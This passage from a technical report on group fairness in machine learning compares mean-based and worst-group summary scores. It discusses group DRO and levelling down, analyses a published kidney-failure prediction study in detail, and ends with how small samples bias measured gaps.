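Diana and colleagues prove that ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the largest loss within ε of the lowest achievable value. With ε = 0.01, that is about 5,500 rounds for three groups and about 17,000 for 30 groups. The final model picks at random among the models from all the rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model for each round's weights, which is realistic for linear regression but not for minimising classification errors.

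*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adapted the game to neural networks. Its method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), updates the group weights continually during a single training run and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Developers have since applied it in medicine, including in a stroke-diagnosis model that uses the exponential update on 12 demographic groups (*FAST-CAD*, 2025).

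### When fixed weights would give the same model

If a developer knew the regulator's final weights in advance, ordinary weighted training could replace the game. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the loss is continuous and convex in the model's parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions, it does not matter whether the learner or the regulator moves first, and the game has an equilibrium in which the model that minimises the maximum also minimises a mean with one fixed set of weights.

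In the forecasting example, if the small group has weight q and the large group 1 − q, the forecast q minimizes the weighted mean. The minimax forecast of 0.6 therefore corresponds to weights of 0.6 and 0.4. These weights differ from both the population shares and equal weights, and they depend on the data. If the small group's variance were 0.3 instead of 0.2, its weight would be 0.65. Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding the right weights requires solving the worst-case problem anyway. Even with those weights, minimizing the weighted mean is guaranteed to give the minimax model only if there is a single minimum, which strict convexity ensures.

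Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks do not, so there may be no group weights for which minimising the weighted mean also minimises the maximum. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample, simplified here to three models and two groups. The two groups' losses are 0 and 1 under the first model, 1 and 0 under the second, and 0.6 and 0.6 under the third. The third model has the smallest maximum, but it never has the lowest weighted mean, because one of the other two always has a weighted mean of 0.5 or less. Choosing between the first two with equal probability would give each group an expected loss of 0.5, which is lower than the third model's 0.6. Diana and colleagues allow randomised models for this reason.

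### The largest gap and the largest loss

Every gap subtracts the reference group's loss, and in all three scores the weights on the gaps add up to 1. With signed gaps, one extra mistake in a reference group of n people therefore *improves* the score by 1/n. Developers usually add the score to the average loss as a penalty, and the average loss offsets this effect while the penalty is small. But if the reference group is half the population, training rewards mistakes on its members once the penalty counts for more than half as much as the average loss. This is also why, in the extreme solution described earlier, a heavy penalty gives everyone in the reference group a predicted probability of 0.

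Minimising the largest gap can therefore give a very different model from minimising the largest loss. Suppose the variance in the small group is 2 instead of 0.2. A forecast of 1 then minimises the largest loss, with losses of 1 in the large group and 2 in the small one. The gap between the groups' losses at a forecast of θ is 3 − 2θ, which is zero only when θ is 1.5. Both groups then have a loss of 2.25, which is higher than either group's loss at a forecast of 1.

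Minimising an ordinary weighted mean of the losses cannot give a forecast of 1.5, because the best forecast equals the small group's weight, which cannot exceed 1. Reaching 1.5 would require a weight of 1.5 on the small group and −0.5 on the other. Diana and colleagues note that algorithms for equalising errors generally need negative weights like these, which can make the weighted squared error non-convex. A gap between two convex losses need not be convex, so the equivalence between minimising the maximum and minimising a weighted mean does not carry over from losses to gaps.

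Diana and colleagues also give a short argument for minimizing the largest group loss. If any model gives every group the same error rate e, a minimax model's largest group error is at most e, so no group does worse under the minimax model than under equal errors.

On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model's largest group error was about 0.325 and its smallest was 0.295. The equal-error model gave every group an error between 0.38 and 0.39. Both models used the same type of classifier, but these are errors on the training data. On Seoul bicycle rental data, with seasons as groups, equalising errors only raised the errors for autumn and winter to the level of the other seasons.

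The choice of base metric can make either objective trivial. If the loss is the share of positive cases a model misses, flagging everyone brings the loss to zero in every group and closes every gap in the true positive rate. The objective therefore also needs a term for overall error. In Diana and colleagues' results on COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in the worst-off group. Reducing the worst-group rate to 0.05 raised overall error to 0.39, and reducing it to zero raised overall error to 0.44.

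The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports that minimising the largest loss does not guarantee small gaps, although some studies it covers found that better worst-case performance also improved measures of equality between groups. In the example with a variance of 2, the minimax forecast still leaves a gap of 1.

In that example, minimising the largest loss puts all the weight on the small group, even though much of that group's loss is noise that no forecast can remove. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) distinguishes worst-group loss from worst-group regret, where a group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss any allowed model could give it. Minimising the largest regret gives a forecast of 0.5, whether the variance is 0.2 or 2. The paper itself proposes maximising the worst group's relative improvement.

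### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while helping no one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the levelling-down objection to philosophers including Derek Parfit, who used it against the view that equality is good in itself. Diana and colleagues apply the objection to models that predict which children are at risk of harm. Almost everyone such a model serves is disadvantaged, so raising one group's errors does not transfer anything from rich to poor.

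Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down across four prediction tasks based on US census data. The cause was a method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise both true positive and false positive rates. This method can only use rates that are achievable in the group that is hardest to predict. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, fell by 5.7 percentage points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-off subgroup.

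An auditor who tracked overall accuracy would probably have caught this levelling down, because accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary training in only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a race or sex gap. Levelling down is easier to miss with many intersectional subgroups, because most people then belong to neither the best-served nor the worst-served group, so changes in those two barely affect overall accuracy (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023, *Fair Without Leveling Down*).

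Maheshwari and colleagues compared four fairness methods with ordinary training on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to detect smiling. FairGrad, which adjusts group weights during training according to how fairly the model treats each group, raised the best subgroup's false positive rate from 0.08 to 0.14 and the worst subgroup's from 0.36 to 0.39. Yet a common unfairness measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the best and worst groups' performance, improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. That improvement is within the variation between runs, but the harm to the best subgroup clearly exceeds that variation. Adversarial training, which penalises a model if its internal representation reveals a person's group, lowered the two false positive rates to 0.07 and 0.32. On a dataset of written answers scored for anxiety, it did slightly worse than ordinary training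 for both the best subgroup (0.28 against 0.27) and the worst (0.53 against 0.50), though these differences are within the variation between runs. Every method in the study levelled down to some degree on at least one combination of dataset and metric.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure that combines absolute and relative performance:

α × (1 − worst group's rate) + (1 − α) × relative term.

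Lower values are meant to be fairer, but the relative term is printed as (1 − best rate) / (1 − worst rate). This ratio equals 1 when all groups are equal and falls as the gap widens, so greater inequality is scored as fairer. Subtracting the ratio from 1 fixes this and is probably what was intended.

In their example, one model has rates of 0.50 for the worst-off group and 0.60 for the best-off, and a second has 0.65 and 0.95. The second is better for both groups, but with the corrected term it counts as fairer only if α is above 0.81, which is the threshold they report. They recommend α = 0.5 by default and 0.75 when the worst-off group matters most, and at both values the corrected measure still rates the first model as fairer. The scores in their results table fit the printed formula, so the group rates are better evidence than the scores.

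Another reply is to set a floor for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group to rule out levelling down. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) requires that no group's loss be higher than it would have been without the fairness intervention.

A no-harm rule like this can block improvements that many people would want. In the forecasting example, ordinary training gives a forecast of 0.06, and any higher forecast harms the large group, so the rule would leave the small group with its loss of 1.09. Training a separate classifier for each group, as the *Selective Demographic Experts* method does, can avoid this problem. But Diana and colleagues note that using protected attributes to make predictions is illegal in some areas, such as credit and insurance.

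Levelling down also occurs outside prediction. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a discrimination settlement to reduce demographic differences in who sees its ads. The system reduced the differences measured under the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require total views to stay the same.

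The objection is weaker when groups compete for a fixed number of places. If a company has ten jobs to fill, selecting fewer people from one group means selecting more from another, so the other group benefits. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend giving more weight to relative performance where the law requires similar outcomes, as the four-fifths rule does in hiring.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier with several groups

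A model is Pareto efficient if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's, and the set of efficient models is the Pareto front. Under mild conditions, minimising any weighted mean of group losses gives a model on this front. Minimising the maximum usually does too, but it can fail when models tie. If the worst-off group's loss cannot be reduced, many models share the same maximum, including some with needlessly high losses for the other groups. Diana and colleagues deal with ties by minimising average loss subject to a cap on every group's loss. Raising the cap slightly can lower the average a lot.

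Fairness penalties can push a model off the Pareto front, meaning that another model would be better for at least one group and no worse for any other. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) trained logistic regressions to predict employment on three samples of US census data, with men and women as the groups. In all three samples, the models moved well away from the front as the penalty increased.

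Tanji and colleagues' alternative, BADR, searches only among models that minimise some weighted mean of the group losses, and adjusts the weights to find the model that scores best on a chosen fairness measure. They report that BADR did better on the chosen measure than minimax training or fixed group weights, without losing accuracy on test data. A developer could in principle use any of this report's three scores as that measure.

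*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* uses a broader definition of the frontier, which excludes a model only if another is at least as good on every group's loss and on the gap between groups, and better on at least one of these. A levelled-down model can therefore stay on the frontier because its gap is smaller. In the forecasting example with a variance of 2, every forecast from 1 to 1.5 is on this broader frontier, although those above 1 are worse for both groups than a forecast of 1.

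For linear regression with two groups, the paper rules this out when the difference in noise between the groups is no larger than the extra loss from using the other group's best model. In our example that extra loss is 1, so a variance of 0.2 meets this condition and a variance of 2 does not.

With more than two groups, the frontier also depends on how the gaps are combined. Suppose one model has error rates of 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30 in four groups, and another has 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. The second is worse for one group and better for none. The largest pairwise gap is 0.20 for both, so the second model is not on the frontier if unfairness is measured by the largest gap. But its mean pairwise gap is 0.117, compared with 0.133 for the first, so it stays on the frontier if the gaps are averaged. The mean gap can therefore shrink when one group's error rate rises toward the middle of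 the range and no other group's changes. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* leaves open which ways of combining gaps allow weighted means to recover the whole frontier.

A developer who has chosen a point on the frontier may still not reach it, because limited data can raise one group's error while lowering another's. Collecting more data from a small group can help, but it is a separate decision from giving the group more weight. If the groups differ greatly and little is known about their characteristics, the paper recommends collecting similar amounts of data from each.

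### Experiments with neural networks

Sagawa and colleagues compared close equivalents of all three objectives, applied to losses. Ordinary training minimises the population-weighted mean loss. Group balancing, which samples every group equally often, minimises the group-weighted mean, and group DRO minimises the maximum.

The experiments used three datasets in which a clue usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Each group combines a correct answer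 with the presence or absence of the clue, so accuracy among blond men is a true positive rate.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Group balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
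| MultiNLI | Average accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst-group accuracy | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, balancing produced most of the improvement for the worst group and lowered average accuracy by about two points. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by another three to six points. On MultiNLI, balancing made both accuracies slightly worse, apparently because it overweighted the rarest group, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points. The average worsens much less than in the forecasting example because a neural network can learn to recognise the bird as well as the background, so the groups compete less.

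These results depend heavily on preventing overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence with standard settings, the networks reached about 99% to 100% accuracy on every training group. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, the weights make hardly any difference. With these settings, worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% for both ordinary training and group DRO.

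Group DRO's advantage appeared when a strong penalty on large parameters, or ending training early, kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training, which traded accuracy on the smallest group for accuracy on the rest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also stresses that, without strong regularisation, group DRO can produce a model as biased as one from ordinary training.

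Small groups are the most prone to overfitting. In the Waterbirds model trained with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss before taking the maximum, where the developer tunes the constant C. With C = 2, this adds 0.02 for a group of 8,000 and 0.09 for a group of 500, so training concentrates on the small group even when its training loss looks acceptable. If C is too large, results improve for the small groups but worsen for the large ones. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

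Fairness training also helps less as the number of groups grows. In Maheshwari and colleagues' tests on CelebA, the best fairness method beat ordinary training by 0.26 in the worst-off group when one attribute defined the groups, but by only 0.03 when four did. The worst-off group's results got worse under every method as the researchers added attributes, which they think happened because each subgroup had fewer training examples.

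More recent work mostly supports the earlier findings, with some limits. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on the Adult income data of 0.08 for ordinary training, 0.56 for group DRO and 0.61 for its own method, which also allows for uncertainty about each group's data. The ordinary model's average accuracy was only 0.55, and such a weak baseline probably exaggerates the benefit. For image generators trained on faces, *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) found that both minimax training and reweighting reduced differences in loss between groups, by amounts that varied with the type of model.

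Group DRO protects against changes in group sizes, but not against changes within the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of examples inside the smallest groups between training and testing. Most existing methods then lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and one that had done very well on the original CelebA data fell by about 35%. A hospital could see a similar drop if the patients it treats from a small group differ from those in its training data.

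## What happened when all three were tried on kidney disease prediction?

Nakamoto and colleagues used the records of about 68,000 people with chronic kidney disease. They combined gaps, whereas the neural-network experiments had combined the groups' losses. They then used each of the three summary scores to choose a model. They posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January and October 2026. The senior author, Rose, lists it in *Selected Publications* as a 2026 paper in the statistics journal *Biometrics*. The results changed between the two revisions. The October figures are current, but the January version is still useful because it reports more models.

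### One penalty weight per group

The method starts from logistic regression, which predicts each person's probability of kidney failure, and adds the penalty described earlier:

L = −Σ_i [Y_i ln P_i + (1 − Y_i) ln(1 − P_i)] + Σ_g λ_g n_g U_g.

Here Y_i is 1 if person i developed kidney failure and 0 otherwise, and P_i is the predicted probability. The first sum is the usual prediction loss. In the second, U_g is the average predicted probability among true cases in the reference group minus the average among true cases in group g, and λ_g is the penalty weight for group g.

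Standard software can't minimise this loss directly, so Nakamoto and colleagues convert it into ordinary classification with a weight on each person. They first give every mistake a cost of 1. Flagging a true case in group g narrows that group's gap, which earns a reward. Flagging a true case in the reference group widens every gap, which adds a cost. A person's weight is the difference between the cost of not flagging them and the cost of flagging them. If m_g is the number of true cases in group g and m_r the number in the reference group, the weights are:

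| Person | Weight |
|---|---|
| Anyone without the outcome | 1 |
| True case in group g | 1 + λ_g n_g / m_g |
| True case in the reference group | 1 − Σ λ_g n_g / m_r |

Someone who belongs to two groups gets both additions. White patients are the reference group in the kidney data. With λ = 0.05 for each of the other three groups, a Black patient who develops kidney failure counts as 1.76 people, an Asian patient as 1.69, and a white patient as 0.67.

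The penalty adds a total weight of λ_g n_g to the cases (patients with kidney failure) in group g and takes the same amount from the white cases, so the total weight of all cases stays the same. If λ is above about 0.15 for all three groups, the weight of a white case becomes negative. The method then uses the absolute value and relabels the person as someone who did not develop kidney failure.

The conversion is approximate because the original penalty rises linearly with the predicted probability, while weighted logistic regression uses a logarithmic loss. The fitted model therefore does not exactly minimise the function above. This matters less than it might, because the developer tries many values of λ and compares the resulting models instead of relying on any one value.

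An appendix applies the same approach to gaps in the overall error rate, using random forests instead of logistic regression. In that version the weights of people without the outcome change too, because false alarms also count as errors.

### How the three scores enter

The loss multiplies every penalty by group size, although the penalty weights can offset this. The developer uses the three summary scores only to choose among the trained models.

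Each candidate is a random set of three penalty weights, drawn independently from a distribution that makes every order of magnitude equally likely. The algorithm fits a model for each candidate using cross-validation, which divides the patients into several parts, or folds, trains on all but one, and tests on the one left out. It picks the candidate with the best average score and refits that model on all the data. The score is −s, where lower is better:

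−s = αU + (1 − α)A.

U is the chosen summary score, with negative gaps set to zero, divided by its value for the unpenalised model. A is the accuracy lost relative to the unpenalised model, divided by that model's accuracy minus 0.5. The fairness weight α takes ten values from 0.1 to 0.99. With three summary scores, this gives 30 versions of the selection score. All 30 are applied to the same candidate models, so any difference between the chosen models comes from the scoring, not the training.

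Even a fairness weight of 0.1 is substantial because of the rescaling. The unpenalised kidney model in the January version had an accuracy of 0.95, so losing one percentage point of accuracy adds only 1/45 to A, while closing every gap lowers U by 1. Closing every gap would therefore offset an accuracy loss of up to 5 points with α = 0.1, and up to 45 points with α = 0.5. Most of the ten fairness weights thus amount to nearly the same preference, which helps explain why many of them led to identical models.

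A more serious problem is that accuracy is a poor safeguard when the outcome is rare. About 4% of the patients developed kidney failure, so a model that flagged nobody would be right about 96% of the time, slightly more often than the unpenalised model. It would also have no gaps between groups, because it would miss every case in every group. It would therefore score better than every model in the paper. The search didn't produce such a model, since the penalties only move weight between cases, but nothing in the score discourages a candidate that closes a gap by missing more cases elsewhere.

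### The simulations

Nakamoto and colleagues tested the method on simulated data before using patient data. Each simulated population had a million people, nine input variables and three overlapping groups, with everyone outside the groups as the reference. Group membership changed how some inputs affected the outcome, which created gaps in the true positive rate. They used three settings with different group sizes, and in each they generated the data and ran the search 1,000 times, usually with 40 candidate sets of penalty weights.

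| Setting | Group sizes (share of population) | Approximate weights in the population-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32%, 20%, 37% | 36%, 22%, 42% |
| 2 | 1%, 20%, 37% | 2%, 34%, 64% |
| 3 | 2%, 2%, 3% | 29%, 29%, 43% |

The choice of summary score made a substantial difference only in the second setting. At the same fairness weight, selecting on the maximum instead of the population-weighted mean lowered the largest gap by 7 percentage points and accuracy by 4 points.

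The last column of the table explains most of this. In the first and third settings, the population weights are close to one third each, so the two means are nearly equal. Only the second setting has a group with almost no population weight. A gap of 0.30 in that group adds 0.005 to the population-weighted mean, but it could be the maximum. Disagreement between the scores depends on how unequal the group sizes are, which a setting with three equally small groups doesn't test.

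The penalty itself reduced accuracy more when all the groups were small. In the January version, a fairness weight of 0.5 lowered the population-weighted mean by 8 points and accuracy by 3 points in the first setting. In the third, it lowered both by 7 points. Results also varied more between runs in the third setting, and less when the search tried more candidates. With three penalty weights to choose, 40 candidates allow only three or four values per group, so the search may miss the combination with the best summary score.

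The researchers compared their method with Fairlearn's reductions method, which limits unfairness with a constraint instead of a penalty. No model from Fairlearn's method beat theirs on both average fairness and accuracy. Their method took 46 minutes on average and Fairlearn's took 9, but the 46 minutes included evaluating all 30 selection scores.

These simulations provide little evidence about chance error in small groups, because in a population of a million, a group with a 1% share still has 10,000 members, about seven times as many as the smallest group in the kidney data.

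### The patients

The patients came from the American Family Cohort, a collection of electronic health records from primary care practices across the United States. The researchers used measurements and diagnoses from 2017 and 2018 to predict end-stage kidney failure in 2019. They included people aged 35 or over with at least two diagnosis codes for chronic kidney disease and a systolic blood pressure of 140 or more at some point in those two years. This left 67,901 patients, of whom 2,817 developed kidney failure.

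Race and ethnicity determined the weights in training but were not predictors, so the model could not assign someone a higher risk for being Asian. It could only give more importance to clinical signs that are common among Asian patients who go on to kidney failure. How far it could close that gap therefore depended on how distinctive those signs were.

The records were also incomplete. The best-known measure of kidney function, the estimated filtration rate, was missing for 55% of patients, and a standard blood-sugar measure was missing for 66%. The model used indicators of missing values as predictors, which keeps these patients in the analysis but doesn't recover the information. The missing data may be one reason why the model found so few cases. In the January version, the unpenalised model identified only 36% of the people who developed kidney failure, even though it flagged anyone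 with a predicted risk above 15%, a low threshold chosen to limit missed cases.

The researchers left out two groups, American Indian and Alaska Native patients and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, because the data included too few of them. Both groups face known disparities in kidney disease. The "maximum" in this study is therefore the largest gap among the three groups big enough to include.

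Even for those three groups, the paper gives inconsistent sizes. Its table of model performance lists about 2,700 Hispanic non-white patients, but its table of patient characteristics lists 32,927, or 48.5% of the sample. The second figure can't be right for a non-white group, because the same table lists 53,793 white patients, which leaves at most 14,108 others. The larger number may include white Hispanic patients or be a coding error. The calculations here use 2,700. With 32,927, Hispanic non-white patients would have 77% of the weight in the population-weighted mean instead of 22%.

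### What each score chose

Without a penalty, the October model's gaps in the true positive rate were 0.06 for Black patients, 0.15 for Asian patients and 0.08 for Hispanic non-white patients. The paper reports the population-weighted mean for each model but not the other two scores. The next table gives all three scores, calculated from the published gaps, for the unpenalised model, a model selected on the population-weighted mean, and one selected on the maximum.

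| Model | Black | Asian | Hispanic non-white | Population-weighted mean | Group-weighted mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.15 |
| Selected on population-weighted mean | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| Selected on maximum | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.04 |

Both penalised models are better than the unpenalised one by every score. By the population-weighted mean, the first is three times better than the second, but by the maximum, the second is two and a half times better than the first. The two are indistinguishable by the group-weighted mean. Black patients make up two thirds of the weight in the population-weighted mean and Asian patients about an eighth, so a model with no gap for Black patients can have a gap of 0.10 for Asian patients and still look nearly fair by that measure.

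In the October revision, the text attributes results to group weighting that the table lists under population weighting. The sentence may be left over from the January version, where selecting by either score gave the same model. A reader who relied on the text would be wrong about which score worked.

The choice of model affects how many cases are found overall as well as the gaps for Black and Asian patients, but the table shows only the gaps. The overall true positive rate was 0.38 for the model selected on the population-weighted mean and 0.32 for the one selected on the maximum, so the second model missed about 170 more of the 2,817 people with kidney failure.

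The overall rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by their numbers of cases, which were 1,891 for white patients, 539 for Black patients, 104 for Asian patients and about 215 for Hispanic non-white patients. Combining these numbers with the gaps gives the following rough estimates of who those people are.

| Estimated true positive rate | Selected on population-weighted mean | Selected on maximum |
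|---|---|---|
| White | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Hispanic non-white | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Asian | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Selecting on the maximum cut the gap for Asian patients from 0.10 to 0.04. The gap shrank because the model found fewer cases among white patients, while finding almost no more among Asian patients. Black patients had the largest loss, with about 50 more missed cases out of 539. Compared with the other model, this is very close to levelling down, and the worst-group outcome is practically the same under both.

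These estimates come from rounded figures, so each could be off by about 0.01. They also assume that Black and Hispanic non-white patients did no better than white patients under the first model. The published gaps appear to be cut off at zero, which would hide any such advantage. If the rate for Black patients was 0.05 above the white rate, the first model's Asian rate would be about 0.27, and selecting on the maximum would have helped Asian patients by about 0.02. That is still much less than the fall in the gap.

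Part of the loss might be avoidable. Both models flag people above a predicted risk of 15%, but weighted training changes the predicted risks, so the same threshold can flag many more people with one model than the other. A lower threshold for the second model would find more cases in every group but also raise more false alarms. Comparing the models when each flags the same number of patients would show whether the second is worse at recognising kidney failure or just predicts lower risks.

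### Six models in the January version

The January version describes 67,397 patients and six different penalised models, which cover all 30 selection scores. The table gives the three summary scores, recomputed from the models' gaps.

| Selected on (fairness weight) | Black | Asian | Hispanic non-white | Population-weighted mean | Group-weighted mean | Maximum | True positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
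| No penalty | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Group (0.1), population (0.1–0.2) | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Group (0.2–0.3) | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.077 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Group (0.4 and up), population (0.3 and up) | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Maximum (0.1) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
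| Maximum (0.2–0.6) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Maximum (0.7 and up) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The ranking again depends on the score. The model in the fourth row does best on the two means, while the one selected on the maximum with a fairness weight between 0.2 and 0.6 does best on the maximum. None of the three models selected on the maximum does much better on the population-weighted mean than a model with no penalty.

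Selecting models by the group-weighted mean or the population-weighted mean gave mostly the same results here, although Asian patients get a third of the weight under the first and an eighth under the second. This agreement may not generalise, because every model selected under either mean had closed the gaps for Black and Hispanic non-white patients, leaving only the gap for Asian patients. When candidates differ in only one gap, both means must rank them identically.

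Levelling down is evident, even without case counts, in the model selected on the maximum with a fairness weight of 0.1. Its overall true positive rate is 0.07 lower than the unpenalised model's. The gaps for Black and Hispanic non-white patients are unchanged, so those two groups and white patients must have lost the same amount, about 0.07. The Asian gap narrowed by 0.07, so the rate for Asian patients stayed the same. The maximum improved from 0.24 to 0.17, although the true positive rate did not rise for any group.

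The last model closed the Asian gap completely. The same kind of calculation as before gives Asian patients a true positive rate of about 0.36, up from between 0.15 and 0.19. (The starting rate is uncertain because the group rates in one of the paper's tables don't match the gaps in the other. For example, they give a gap of 0.20 for Asian patients instead of 0.24.) This is a large improvement for people whom the original model mostly missed. But the gap for Hispanic non-white patients nearly doubled, to 0.13. Selecting on the maximum can greatly help the worst-served group or not help it at all, with similar effects on the score.

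Nakamoto and colleagues preferred the model in the second row. It reduced their mean gap by 78% with no visible loss of accuracy and detected slightly more cases than the unpenalised model. They acknowledged that substantial unfairness remained for Asian patients, who made up 2% of the sample. This model's result is the easiest in the study to defend to anyone who cares about the total number of missed cases, because the model helped Black and Hispanic non-white patients without obviously harming others.

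They rejected all five models from Fairlearn's method as unsuitable. Two found only 13% and 15% of cases, and the other three had an accuracy of 0.32 or less because they flagged most patients. The largest gap was smaller in all five than in the unpenalised model. The comparison may have put the two models that found few cases at a disadvantage, because Fairlearn's algorithm is designed to minimise mistakes overall, whereas a 15% threshold allows many false alarms in order to find more cases.

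It was sensible to reject the Fairlearn model that found 15% of cases, but the paper's own selection score doesn't justify doing so. With the maximum and a fairness weight of 0.1, that model scores better than the penalised model chosen under those settings, because its largest gap is smaller (0.12 against 0.17) and its accuracy is at least as high. The researchers also had to require that the model find a reasonable share of cases, which is not part of the score. Adding the overall true positive rate to the score would have made that requirement explicit.

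### What 104 cases can show

Much of the disagreement between the summary scores comes down to Asian patients, and only 104 of the 1,434 in the October data developed kidney failure. The true positive rate depends on those 104 people alone. If a model identifies a share p of m cases, the standard error of that share, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

√(p(1 − p) / m).

With p = 0.25 and m = 104, the standard error is about 0.04. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either way, so a measured gap of 0.04 for Asian patients is compatible with a true value anywhere from a gap of about 0.13 to an advantage of about 0.05. For white patients, with 1,891 cases, the standard error is 0.01.

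Model selection relies on even fewer people. Each of the five cross-validation folds has about 21 Asian cases, so the standard error of their true positive rate is about 0.09. Identifying one more patient raises that rate by almost 0.05. Averaging over the folds recovers some precision, but the maximum is calculated from noisy gaps in each fold before averaging, which tends to inflate it.

Two candidate models are easier to compare than these standard errors suggest, because both are tested on the same patients and chance affects them in similar ways. The comparison depends on how many people one model flags and the other doesn't. That number can be very small for Asian patients, for whom a difference of 0.02 in true positive rate corresponds to two people.

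The change between versions is another sign that the Asian results are fragile. The January and October samples differ by only about 500 patients out of 68,000, but the unpenalised model's Asian gap fell from 0.24 to 0.15. If the white rate stayed the same, a difference of nine or ten Asian patients would account for that drop. The researchers also moved from three folds to five, and other changes to the analysis may have contributed.

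This uncertainty matters most for the models with high fairness weights. In the October revision, the largest gap was 0.06 at a high weight, compared with 0.04 at a lower weight. In January, the largest gap rose from 0.11 to 0.13 when the fairness weight on the maximum went above 0.6. For the group-weighted models in the January table, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 also increased the group-weighted mean and lowered accuracy.

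None of this could happen if selection and reporting used the same numbers. If a higher fairness weight led to a less fair model, that model must have been selected for its accuracy, and the lower fairness weight, which puts more emphasis on accuracy, would have favoured it too. The scores calculated within folds probably differ from the gaps in the published tables, and the search probably picked candidates that scored well in the folds by chance.

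The standard error is about 0.02 for Black patients, 0.03 for Hispanic non-white patients and 0.04 for Asian patients, so a difference of 0.02 is within the range of chance whichever group had the largest gap. The rise to 0.06 therefore doesn't show that a strong emphasis on fairness backfires. The results also don't show that a fairness weight of 0.9 gives a fairer model than one of 0.5. Nakamoto and colleagues warn that their method may vary a lot for small groups and that other methods could do better there. When models were selected on the maximum, the overall true positive rate fell from 0.38 to 0.32. This fall is much better established in this study than the benefit to Asian patients, because it is based on 2,817 cases instead of 104.

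## How do small groups distort each score, and how can the distortion be corrected?

In the kidney study, chance could have made the measured gap for Asian patients too large or too small, but most versions of the three summary scores come out too high on average. A model that treats every group identically therefore still looks unfair in a finite sample.

### A perfectly even model

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 40 groups, and an analyst tests it on 50 people from each. The standard error of a group's measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, so one group could easily score 74% and another 86%. Each group's gap is the difference between its measured accuracy and the true rate of 0.8, so the true value of every score is zero. The absolute value of a normally distributed error averages 0.80 standard errors, and the largest of 40 such errors averages 2.16. Multiplying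 these averages by 0.057 gives the scores the analyst should expect.

| Score | Expected value for the even model |
|---|---|
| Mean of signed gaps | 0 |
| Mean of gaps cut off at zero | 0.023 |
| Mean of absolute gaps | 0.045 |
| Largest gap | 0.12 |
| Best group's rate minus worst group's | 0.24 |

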